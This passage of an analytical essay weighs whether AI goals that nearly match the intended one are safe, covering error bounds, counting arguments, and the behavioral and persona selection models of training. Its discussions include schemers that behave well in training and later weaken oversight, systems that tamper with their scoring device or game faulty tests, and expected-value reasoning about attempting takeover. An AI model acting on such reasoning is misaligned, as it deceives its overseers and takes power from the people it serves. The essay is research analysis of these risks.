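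Simpler goals may be more likely to result from training, since there is evidence that machine learning tends to favour simple solutions. But how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it. In most languages, the human goal with a spike at the worst state takes longer to write down than the human goal alone, though it could be shorter in a language with a special symbol for that spike. Cross and colleagues observe that the choice of language can make the probability of a given goal arbitrarily large or small. The argument therefore depends on which language real training in effect uses. That makes the likelihood of spikes a question about inductive bias, which a later section discusses.

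People who hold the pessimistic view have a partial answer. If developers want a guarantee of safety, a test that a catastrophic goal can pass is not enough by itself, however unlikely that goal is. A developer who would accept a small risk can reply that engineers rarely have such guarantees. But the acceptable risk depends on what could go wrong. For a system that could reshape the whole world and could not be corrected afterwards, one catastrophic goal in a thousand would be far too many.

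A better answer is that some disastrous near misses are not contrived. The examples above with mild consequences, such as the restaurant agent that slightly overvalues meals, have ordinary goals, while the spike that leads to the worst state looks artificial. But a system could value a high reading on whatever device records its score. This goal is simple to describe, and it agrees with the intended goal except in the rare situations where somebody, perhaps the system itself, has interfered with the device. These situations are spikes that random testing would almost never reach, but a capable system would have a reason to look for them.

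The theorems about catastrophic goals also describe what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, and no real system has unlimited power. In the railway table, the near miss was almost as good as doing nothing when k was 1, and Neth's department can gain from chasing publications for quite a while before it loses. To avoid the danger of extreme power, Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit it, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

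## The view that most nearly right goals are safe enough

The disastrous near misses in the railway and spike examples are all badly wrong somewhere. People who think most near misses are safe enough start from this fact and argue that a goal with only small errors does little harm, however hard a system pursues it.

### Small errors everywhere

The argument has a short proof. Let u(x) be the value of option x by the intended goal and v(x) its value by the system's goal. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any option the system could choose. Let b be the best option by u, and c the option the system picks, which is the best by v. Then

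u(c) ≥ v(c) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no option scores higher than c under v. The system therefore loses at most 2ε, as measured by the intended goal. It loses that much only if its own goal overrates c by ε and underrates b by ε.

The earlier assistant with a weight of 2.9 underrates replies by at most 1 point and never overrates them, so it can lose at most 1 point by choosing the wrong reply. If its errors could go in both directions, it could lose up to 2. The loss can't exceed the difference between its error on the best reply and its error on the chosen one, so an assistant that underrated every reply by exactly 5 points would still choose the best one.

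The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so the same limit applies to a system that compares ten replies and one that searches every possible reply. Optimization pressure therefore does serious damage only if it can reach an option that the goal scores very inaccurately. The limit also applies to tasks with many steps. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the system's reward is never off by more than 0.01, a system that maximizes its total over 1,000 steps ends at most 20 points below the best possible total.

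Some researchers conclude that failures under heavy optimization come from goals generalizing badly to new situations, not from the goals being approximate. In a familiar story, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras to reduce the number of live ones. The number of dead cobras was a fair measure of progress while people caught wild snakes, but it became useless once people bred snakes for the payment. The measure failed because the situation had changed, so counting dead snakes more precisely would not have helped.

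Yudkowsky now describes the danger in similar terms. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude to produce a goal that includes love, happiness and honor and leaves out only music and freedom. He expects goals whose terms are roughly right in training but whose highest-scoring outcomes outside training are far from what anyone hoped for.

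Both sides can therefore accept the proof and still disagree about trained systems, because good behaviour in training does not show that a goal is close to the intended one in every situation. A later section discusses whether any test can show this.

A goal that is close to the intended one for every option is safe enough, but a goal can sometimes be safe without being that close. Suppose the score a system gives each option is the option's intended value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, with the errors spread three times as widely as the values. On average, a tenth of the amount by which a high-scoring option exceeds the average score is then real value. A system that finds ever higher scores will also find ever higher value, even though its errors grow without limit. This no longer holds if extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows and extreme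 values are not. In that case, the highest-scoring options score highly almost entirely because of error and are worth about as much as options picked at random.

### Slightly wrong proportions

The 2ε limit gives no protection if accuracy, and with it the error, can grow forever. A limit on the share of value lost covers that case. Suppose the intended goal multiplies each attribute by a positive weight and adds up the results, and no attribute is ever negative. The system's goal does the same, but each of its weights is off by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For every option, v(x) then lies between (1 − δ) × u(x) and (1 + δ) × u(x), so

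u(c) ≥ v(c)/(1 + δ) ≥ v(b)/(1 + δ) ≥ u(b) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

If every weight is within 1% of the right one, the system keeps at least 98% of the best possible value. If every weight is within 10%, it keeps at least 82%. The number and size of the attributes make no difference.

Even when this limit keeps the loss of value small, the system's behavior can change completely. Suppose the assistant must give up 3.2 points of pleasantness for each point of accuracy, so that pleasantness = 3.2 × (10 − accuracy). With the intended weight of 3 on accuracy, the best reply has no accuracy and a pleasantness of 32, for a total of 32. An assistant with a weight of 3.5 instead sends a perfectly accurate reply with no pleasantness, which scores 30 under the intended goal. The loss is only about 6%, even though the two replies are at opposite extremes.

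The loss also looks small if the two weights are swapped. If the developers intended a weight of 3.5 on accuracy and the assistant has 3, it sends a reply with no accuracy at all, and the developers lose 3 points out of 35. Developers who would be appalled by that reply should doubt that a weighted sum describes what they want.

How much harm a wrong weight does depends on the shape of the range of options. The replies in this example lie on a straight line, so a small change of weight can move the choice from one end to the other. The restaurant's options in the previous section lay on a curve, so a small error moves the choice only a little. When only one weight is wrong and it is too high, the guaranteed share improves to 1/(1 + δ). The table compares this guarantee with what the restaurant's owner, who values meals and satisfaction equally, actually keeps.

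| Extra weight on meals | Guaranteed share of best value | Share kept on the restaurant's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.2% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.89% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 99.59% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 98.06% |
| 200% | 33.3% | 89.44% |

On the curve, doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss, so very small errors cause almost no loss. On a straight line with an unlucky slope, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the guarantee.

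### Where the protection ends

A system that ignores an attribute gives it a weight of zero, which is an error of 100%, so the guaranteed share of the available value falls to zero. Suppose people value happiness and beauty equally, and a system that counts only happiness must choose between 10 units of happiness with no beauty and 9 units of happiness with 1,000 of beauty. It takes the first option and gets about 1% of the available value. A cap on the missing attribute limits the loss to at most what that attribute could have contributed. In Neth's example, beauty could contribute at most 4.25, and the system that maximized happiness alone fell about 2.4 short of the best total.

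Harms cause a different problem because they are subtracted from benefits. Suppose a system gives benefits 10% too much weight and harms 10% too little. One project has a benefit of 10 and no harm, and another has a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 1,090. Under the intended goal, the projects score +10 and −90, but the system scores them at +11 and +119 and chooses the second. If the second project's benefit and harm were both ten times larger, the system would rate it even higher and the damage would be ten times worse.

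Recording harms as "harm avoided", out of a maximum of 10,000, makes every number positive but doesn't help. The first project now scores 10,010 and the second 9,910, so a system that picks the second keeps 99% of the best value. A guarantee that a system will keep some share of the best value means little unless a score of zero represents an outcome that people would regard as worthless.

The proportional limit also fails if people need some of everything. Suppose accuracy and pleasantness must share a budget of 10 points, and the intended value of a reply is their product. The best reply is (5, 5), worth 25. An assistant that adds the two attributes, with 10% too much weight on accuracy, sends (10, 0), which is worth nothing. An assistant that multiplies them, but overweights accuracy by raising it to the power of 1.1, sends about (5.2, 4.8) and keeps 99.8% of the value. In this example,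 overweighting accuracy does little harm unless the assistant also combines the attributes in the wrong way. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one value, such as boredom, could ruin the future is easiest to understand if human values combine more like a product than a sum.

### Wrong estimates and right choices

A system can also make good choices when its estimates are far off, as long as it ranks the best option first. If the best option beats every other by more than 2ε, a system whose goal is within ε of the intended one everywhere will choose it. Sometimes even much larger errors do no harm.

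Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, studied this in *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward. In one of their examples, two options give rewards of 20 and 18. The learner wrongly assumes that the first reward is always three times the second, so it estimates a single number θ and predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. Whatever the value of θ, at least one prediction is off by 8.5 or more, although the true rewards differ by only 2. But however often the learner has tried each option, its best-fitting θ lies between about 6.7 and 18. Since θ is positive, the learner always correctly ranks the first option higher.

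Banerjee and Gopalan show that this happens in exactly those problems where the fitted model ranks the best option first whatever mixture of options the learner has tried. They prove that in these problems, with noisy payoffs and apart from borderline cases, the regret of two standard learning methods grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. They extend the analysis to problems where the situation changes from round to round and to tasks with several steps. Earlier worst-case results had shown that a model with a fixed error can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

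These results show that bad estimates don't always lead to bad behavior, but they still can. If the two payoffs are 18 and 20 instead, the same learner still prefers the first option and loses 2 per round. With payoffs of 3 and 20, it loses 17 per round. Its assumption favors the first option, which happens to be the right one in the original problem but not in these.

New options can also end the good luck. Suppose the original learner gets a third option that it expects to yield 4θ but that yields only 1. It will choose this option whenever it follows its estimates, and lose 19 each time. Similarly, a system that becomes more capable gains options on which nobody has compared its goal with the intended one.

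### Fragile to what?

Some participants in the debate propose measuring the fragility of value by how much worse the outcome becomes when a system's goal changes slightly and everything else stays the same. This depends on the kind of change and on what happens afterwards, such as how hard the system optimizes and whether anyone can correct it. People who appear to disagree about whether value is fragile may be imagining different changes or making different assumptions about what happens afterwards.

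Leaving out a value completely, as in Yudkowsky's examples, is a natural mistake for someone listing values by hand. Someone describing a face from memory may forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs of faces is unlikely to leave them out. A goal learned from examples may therefore be wrong in many small ways and still contain everything important.

One reply is that a network can recognize faces even if the image it would rate as the most face-like looks strange to a person. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a network as strongly as possible, without other constraints, the result often looks like noise. Optimists answer that richer training data would give networks concepts closer to human ones, but pessimists point out that nobody knows how to measure how close the concepts are in the ways that matter. Two goals with similar representations inside a network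 may be very different by human standards, and a developer has no reliable way to tell.

Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Someone who wants to predict what will happen can be reassured by how well learned concepts usually work. But someone who wants assurance before building a very powerful system may not be persuaded by this at all. They will compare relying on it to designing the world's longest bridge by extrapolating from shorter ones, and will want a calculation for this bridge.

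If one system with a slightly wrong goal quickly takes control of the world, its errors are permanent. If AI systems gain influence slowly, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems' influence grows. Many powerful actors, including companies and political movements, already have aims that differ from the common good, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. Optimists add that even if a slightly wrong goal became permanent, it might produce a future that people today would consider wonderful, though not the best possible.

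The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks because no company is stronger than all its rivals and regulators combined, while an AI system might be. The checks on companies work because power is spread out, so they offer little reassurance about a system that could overrule them.

Capability also affects how much error in a goal is tolerable. A weak system often can't achieve a proxy without also achieving the intended goal. An assistant that can't write a convincing false answer has to be accurate to win approval, so a goal of approval does little harm. As systems get better at achieving the proxy alone, the margin for error shrinks, and a goal that was safe enough for one system may not be safe enough for a more capable successor. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often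 lowers performance on the true objective.

### Slightly odd honesty

Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest. Carlsmith asks what happens if an assistant ends up with slightly odd versions of these qualities. He accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal, pursued extremely hard, leads to a world almost worthless to humans. But he thinks safety mostly depends on motives that apply to actions, such as a refusal to lie, and not to long-term outcomes. He argues that errors in these motives are less dangerous.

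His example compares two AI systems that refuse to lie even when lying would gain them power. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. If the first system is safe, the second may be too, as long as the two concepts still agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Two honest people may disagree about what honesty requires in bizarre hypothetical cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them will lie when the stakes are high.

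Carlsmith compares this to two tasks involving pictures of cats. Recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs takes a decent concept of a cat. Producing the most cat-like image possible takes a much better one, because the search will exploit any flaw in it. He thinks a rule against lying is more like recognition, because the system discards dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds. Even if the system did search for the most "schmonest" action, meaning the most honest one by its slightly wrong concept of honesty, he sees no particular reason why that action should involve taking over the world.

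The weak point is the system's basis for choosing among the remaining options. Suppose it is pursuing an ambitious result, and its odd concept of honesty wrongly approves one in every thousand deceptive plans. If the system considers ten deceptive plans, there is about a 1% chance that the rule approves any of them. If it considers ten thousand, the rule will almost certainly approve at least one, and the system will choose that plan if it serves the result best. The search finds the rule's errors even though the rule is never a target of optimization.

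Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that less human-like concepts make a system's behaviour harder to predict. In a reply published with his essay, a reader goes further and argues that training will direct a system's main planning at results and add rules only as an outer layer, which the system will then treat as an obstacle when it plans. Carlsmith answers that the case against motives like honesty is incomplete. Pessimists have argued that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to worthless outcomes, but he has not seen a comparable argument that a slightly wrong reason for refusing to seize power usually leads a system to seize it.

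### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Some nearly right goals may be safe because they are easy to satisfy fully. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants to score well, and therefore does sloppy safety work that looks good to graders. It proposes giving the AI the high score it wants, so that it may concentrate on useful work that is hard to check. The post presents this as a fallback, since developers should first try to avoid unintended motives. It mainly concerns AIs that cannot yet plausibly overpower their developers.

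A simple calculation shows why such goals might matter for stronger systems. Suppose a system gets 99 of a possible 100 points from what people are willing to give it, and can get the last point only by taking control of everything. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. But if another system's score is proportional to its resources, and people let it have 1% of all resources, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance above 1%.

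Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares doubt that a system's goals would be so modest. In a passage Carlsmith quotes from their book, they argue that a system with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that the system's other motives may outweigh such a preference, including a reluctance to do what a takeover would require and a wish to avoid the consequences of failure. The calculation supports him when takeover is risky, but if success is nearly certain, even a system that is 99% satisfied has a reason to try.

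Slightly different goals might also be tolerable if the system is kind, meaning that it cares to some extent about how things go by other people's values. How much this helps depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose the system divides a large stock of resources between its own aims and human ones, giving human aims 1% of the weight. If each side's value rises in direct proportion to its resources, the system keeps everything, because each unit is worth more to its own aims. If instead each doubling of either side's share adds the same amount of value, it hands over exactly 1%. That could be plenty if humans have modest wants, but a disaster if they wanted the whole stock.

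Kindness can also be slightly wrong, because a system that wants humans to flourish by human standards could misunderstand those standards. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the worry that good forms of kindness are a narrow target. Human kindness may also have arisen from circumstances that AI training will not repeat, although he thinks how much it depended on them is an open question.

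## The view that training itself rules out the harmful variants

The theorems about spikes prove that some disastrous goals nearly match the intended one. A developer can accept the theorems and still not expect to produce such a goal, because training does not pick at random from the goals that fit. If its inductive bias strongly disfavors the contrived ones, nobody has to list them or test for them.

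People reason this way whenever they extend a pattern. Someone who sees the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) expects (4, 4) next. The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through the same three points but then reaches (4, 10), and similar curves can take any value at x = 4. Hardly anyone would bother to test for them. Whether the same confidence is justified for trained networks depends on which goals training tends to produce, and on whether the harmful goals are all as contrived as these curves.

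### What training prefers

Ordinary training avoids some bad solutions that lie close to the good ones it finds. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Their parameters were usually close to those of a network trained the ordinary way, which also fit the training examples but got 98.5% of new ones right.

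One explanation is that a network can implement a simple rule in far more ways than a complicated one. Suppose a network's parameters take up 1,000 bits. If a rule that works on new examples needs 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 settings implement the rule. If memorizing the training answers needs 600 bits, only 2^400 settings do that. Picking at random from all the settings that fit the training data would almost always find the rule.

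Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses results by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, at least in some cases, training behaves roughly as if it drew random networks until one did well on the training data. Carlsmith treats these results as weak evidence and guesses that the path training takes also matters, since training builds a network in small steps and may get stuck with something it built early.

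Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, which counts against spikes. In the earlier example of a world on a line, the catastrophic goal rose from 0.025 to 1 within a distance of 0.003, about 325 times as steeply as the human goal it imitated. A learning method biased toward smoothness would flatten that spike unless a training example fell inside it, and the construction works only if none does.

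### Putting numbers on simplicity

A *simplicity prior* turns the preference for simple solutions into probabilities. It fixes a language for describing goals and gives each goal a weight proportional to 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the goal's shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. In the railway with twenty switches, a goal might copy the human one but give the highest score to a single setting. Naming one setting out of 2^20 takes 20 bits. If the instruction to make an exception takes another 10, this goal has about a billionth of the human goal's weight.

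Together, such goals are less negligible. The spike could go on any of the 2^20 settings, so the spiked goals have a combined 2^−10, or about a thousandth, of the human goal's weight. If one setting in a hundred is disastrous, the harmful ones have about one part in 100,000 of that weight. The worst setting may also be unusually easy to describe, since "every switch turned" is much shorter than an arbitrary list of twenty positions.

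This calculation also assumes that a harmful goal is the human goal plus something extra, but many harmful goals leave something out or replace the human goal altogether. A full description of what people want from an assistant would be long and full of exceptions, while "make the number on the scoring device as high as possible" is short. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the proxy takes 990, a simplicity prior makes the proxy 1,024 times as likely. The same bias that makes spikes unlikely therefore favors a simple proxy over the intended goal when both fit the training equally well.

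How simple a goal is also depends on the language used to describe it. Formal versions of the prior use a *universal machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, and measure a goal by the shortest program that produces it. Any universal machine can be modified to favor a particular goal. For example, a new machine could read the first 20 bits of its input, run the rest on the original machine if those bits are all zeros, and otherwise output one particular catastrophic goal. The new machine can still run every program, with 20 extra bits of input, but a random input produces the catastrophic goal with a probability above 99.9999%. If the default output is the intended goal instead, all other goals together have a probability below one in a million.

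Mathematicians usually don't worry much about which machine is used to measure description length, because description lengths on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and enough data outweighs a fixed difference. This reasoning fails for goals that nearly match the intended one and fit the training data equally well. More data of the same kind never corrects the prior in those cases.

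Nobody would choose either of the rigged machines, but an argument from simplicity still needs a reason to think that training resembles one machine more than another, and that reason has to come from studying networks. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about arguments that harmful goals are simpler. If "simple" means "has a short code in a language that gives likely things short codes," then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely.

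### The counting argument

People who don't know which goals training favors sometimes argue that we should expect an unintended one, because more unintended goals than intended ones fit the training. Most versions of this counting argument concern schemers, AIs that behave well in training only as a means to some long-term end, because almost any long-term end could give an AI a reason to do so.

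In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that scheming is the default outcome. He compared three kinds of system to three kinds of Christian. A system that has the intended goal as its own resembles Christ, who wants exactly what God wants, and there is essentially one way to be like that. A system that defers to an outside statement of the goal resembles Martin Luther, who follows the Bible. There are several systems of this kind, since a system can point to the statement in different ways. A schemer resembles Blaise Pascal, who obeys because he benefits from it. There are a great many possible schemers, because a schemer can have any goal. Hubinger accepts that schemers need more computation. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his case, adds that penalizing computation would probably make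 systems too weak to compete.

Carlsmith separates two versions of the argument. In the strict version, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so, other things being equal, training will select a schemer. He does not rely on this version. In the "hazy" version, which he finds more persuasive, a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled." Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that ordinary training of AI systems capable of scheming would produce schemers.

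Neither version has much bearing on the milder near misses. The assistant in the earlier example will almost certainly end up with a weight on accuracy other than exactly 3, but this is practically harmless on the replies in that example. The number of unintended goals is a poor guide to danger without a separate estimate of how many are harmful.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that agree with all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. By counting, the network should have memorized its examples and failed on new ones, but it learned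 to solve problems it had not seen. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting does not predict what training produces, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger answered that they had counted the wrong things. Counting functions treats every possible table of answers as equally likely. He would instead count the programs or network settings that produce those tables. In the 1,000-bit example above, that count favors the general rule by 2^500 to one, so it predicts that networks will generalize. But Hubinger says that nobody understands the settings of real networks well enough to count them.

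Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, explained how a count that predicts generalization could still favor schemers. A network could contain the instruction "the goal is" followed by whatever bits come next. If it takes 50 particular bits to specify helpfulness, random bits will specify it once in 2^50 tries. For a schemer, nearly any bits that describe a long-term goal will do, because a system with any such goal has reason to give the right answers in training. Byrnes granted that the argument tells us little about systems too weak to scheme, which include the game-playing agents in most experiments on misgeneralization.

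His picture assumes a network with a separate place for its goal and general machinery that can serve any goal put there. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a network. Machinery that can pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for the current one, so a network specialized for its actual tasks is more efficient. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop. Carlsmith's best guess is that, in a direct comparison, the burden of this reasoning outweighs the advantage of schemers' simpler goals. He thinks schemers are most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable long-term goal early and then keeps it.

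Belrose and Pope go further and question whether a system has one precise goal at all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog is snapping at flies or at little black dots, given that the black dots around it are nearly always flies. Belrose and Pope reply that natural selection did not have to make the frog's goal one or the other, since it only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. On this view, most goals that nearly match the intended one are harmless because the situations where they would lead to different behavior never come up. This holds only while the situations stay the same. Human desires once led reliably to children, but contraception now lets people satisfy those desires without having children, and the birth rate in South Korea has fallen below 0.8 children per woman.

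They also argue that networks must be strongly biased toward generalizing the way people want, since networks would otherwise be useless. But networks generalize well partly because developers correct them. When a network generalizes badly, developers notice, guess which gap in the data caused it, and train again. They have become fairly good at predicting what networks will learn from given data, but this method depends on seeing the failure, so it can't correct a goal that diverges from the intended one only in situations nobody tries.

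*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle and a chord of the circle chosen at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made, and the same is true of "a random goal."

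One commenter on the post replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of nearly any space of goals, unless the space is built to favor them. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution often produces legs because they are useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training so that "don't kill people" is useful in the same way. Both agreed that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but they disagreed about how much weight it should carry once we know something about how training works. Two recent models are attempts to describe that process.

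### Selection by behaviour

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model, an account of how reward strengthens circuits. In this model, three kinds of system fit training equally well: schemers; *fitness-seekers*, which want reward or influence in deployment for its own sake; and *kludges*, which are patchworks of narrow motives. A kludge might combine a habit of flattering users with a habit of writing code that recognizes the test cases.

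The differences between fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges appear after training. A capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, and a schemer would try to weaken human oversight. A kludge would probably not carry out any unprecedented plan, since its motives suit only the situations that shaped them. Someone who sees a system cheat on its tests therefore knows little about the danger without knowing which of the three it is.

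This kind of selection removes near misses that earn less reward than a competing goal, but not those that earn the same. Suppose a coding assistant contains one pattern that aims at correct code and another that aims at passing tests, and the first starts with 10,000 times as much influence. Because some tests are faulty, the second earns 1% more reward. If each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence in proportion to its reward, then over 1,000 rounds the second pattern's influence grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, relative to the first's, and ends up about twice as large. If all the tests were sound and both patterns earned the same reward, the first would keep its lead.

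Training selects on behaviour, so it removes goals that lower reward, including the intended goal if the reward contains mistakes. When several goals earn equal reward, the inductive bias determines which one the system learns.

Carlsmith describes how training could replace a slightly wrong goal with a much worse one. Suppose a system already understands that it is in training, and its goal earns slightly less than the maximum reward. Training could repair the goal one exposed flaw at a time, or it could give the system a long-term goal that high reward would help it achieve, which would remove all the shortfalls in reward at once. Carlsmith notes that the argument still needs a reason why giving the system such a long-term goal would be easier than making it want reward for its own sake.

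The behavioral selection model has gaps that its proponents consider serious. It leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, which may matter more than selection. It also leaves out anything like culture, through which copies of a system might influence one another after training ends.

### Selection among characters

Inductive bias may decide which goal a system learns when several fit its training equally well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes what this bias looks like in language models, the networks behind chat assistants. These networks first learn to predict text, which is called *pre-training*. Doing this well requires simulating the many people and fictional characters who appear in the text. *Post-training* then rewards good answers to users. According to the paper, it mostly selects and refines one of these characters,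 the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

They offer two reasons to expect this. First, post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the network already has, though the evidence on this is mixed. Second, learning tends to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. A network that can already simulate characters with goals has little need for a new kind of goal-seeker, as long as training rewards only things that a human-like character might do.

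This bias would make spikes very unlikely, since no familiar character is obsessed with one arbitrary arrangement of the world. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which would make it much easier to look for. But the bias would not rule out the less contrived near misses, because familiar characters include an honest person who gives accuracy a weight of 2.9 instead of 3, a long-winded person who mistakes length for accuracy, and a flatterer who will say anything to please.

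Characters also come with many traits at once, so a small error in training can have wide effects. In the strictest form of the model, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a network initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer, 1.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one. Suppose these three would put a security hole into code, unasked, 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. After three examples of such code, their probabilities become about 0.4%, 55% and 45%. A malicious programmer would presumably do harm in other areas too. Experiments with real language models, described in a later section, have found harmful behaviour spreading in this way.

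If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, and the probabilities would not have changed. These numbers are invented. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form too strong for the evidence, partly because post-trained networks contain some internal features that pre-trained ones lack. But even a looser form means that a system whose behaviour in training nearly matches the intended goal could still have a very different underlying makeup from the intended one. How different depends on what its few lapses imply about its character.

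How much protection the model offers depends on whether the characters are the only source of goals. One extreme view is that the network is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could stop. The opposite view is that the network runs the characters as a computer's operating system runs programs, and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe a position in between. If post-training rewards keeping users engaged, a network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement although no character has that goal, and a careful study of the Assistant's character would miss this correlated proxy.

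Marks and colleagues don't know which view is right. They point out that networks can learn chess from scratch without human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no character to copy. They expect much more post-training to make this more likely, though they saw no sign that their model had become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

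The persona model and the behavioral selection model are compatible, because the characters from pre-training can set the starting odds, which selection by reward then changes. In the coding example, pre-training could give the conscientious pattern its 10,000-to-1 advantage, and 1,000 rounds of slightly faulty reward would still erase it.

The behavioral and persona models imply different responses when a developer finds that an assistant exploits faulty tests. On the behavioral model, the developer should fix the tests, because every pattern that exploits them gains influence until they are fixed. The persona model also suggests telling the assistant during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, which works even if some faults go unnoticed. The assistant may still exploit them, but doing so no longer marks it as a cheat, so it should be less likely to pick up a cheat's other traits.

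## The view that variants can be ruled out in groups

When physicists choose between theories that almost agree, they rarely rule out the rivals one at a time. The philosopher John Earman took an example of eliminative induction from their work on gravity. In general relativity, Einstein's theory, mass curves space and time. In Brans–Dicke theory, a rival from the 1960s, an additional field contributes to gravity. As a number called ω grows, that contribution weakens and the theory's predictions approach those of general relativity. Brans–Dicke theory therefore has a continuous range of variants that nearly match general relativity, one for each large value of ω, much like the assistants whose weight on accuracy is close to 3.

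A single measurement can exclude a large part of the family. In 2002, radio signals between Earth and the Cassini spacecraft passed close to the Sun, whose gravity delayed them. The size of the delay depends on γ, which describes how strongly mass curves space. In general relativity γ is exactly 1, and in Brans–Dicke theory it is (ω + 1)/(ω + 2), which is always less than 1. *Testing scalar-tensor theories and PPN parameters in Earth orbit* (2014) gives the Cassini result as γ = 1 + (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵. Allowing for twice the stated uncertainty, γ can be no lower than about 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which rules out every value of ω from 0 to about 40,000.

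No measurement of this kind can exclude the whole family, because some uncertainty always remains and a large enough ω always fits within it. Physicists can accept this because, if ω is 50,000, signals passing the Sun behave almost exactly as they would under general relativity, and engineers planning a spacecraft's route don't need to know which theory is true. Developers could likewise stop ruling out goals once every remaining one was within some small ε of the intended goal in every situation, since pursuing such a goal loses at most 2ε as measured by the intended one.

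The limit of 40,000 depends on the rival theory differing from general relativity only through ω. If the additional field has a mass, its effect fades faster with distance, and *Gravitational radiation from compact binary systems in the massive Brans-Dicke theory* (2011) finds that the limit holds only for masses below 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ electronvolts. *Testing General Relativity in Cosmology* (2018) describes broader theories that nearly match general relativity at small scales but depart from it at the scale of the universe, where the data require only that ω be above a few hundred. *General Relativity and Cosmology* (2016) notes that if ω can change over time, a theory could match general relativity now and differ greatly from it in the early universe or the far future.

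Some rivals also can't be ruled out by a given test at all. In the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's theory of gravity, γ is exactly 1, as it is in Einstein's, so no measurement of γ can favor one theory over the other, however precise. *On the Multiple Deaths of Whitehead's Theory of Gravity* explains that this led people to believe, wrongly, that nothing could distinguish the two. Physicists needed a different kind of observation. Similarly, a developer can't catch an assistant that values length by making more comparisons of the same kind.

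Physicists at least have an agreed list of quantities, γ among them, that describe how theories of gravity can differ within the Solar System, but developers have no such list for goals. An assistant's goal might give accuracy a different weight than intended, replace accuracy with length, or favour something different after 2040, and nobody knows what other differences a network could learn. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, argues that even in science no advocate of elimination has properly justified the list of possibilities it starts from. He proposes also admitting what the philosopher Richard Dawid calls meta-empirical evidence. For example, a theory might gain support from the fact that scientists have searched hard for alternatives and found none. People have searched for alternatives to Einstein's theory for a century, but they have only begun to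 search for the goals a network might learn.

### A driving test for goals

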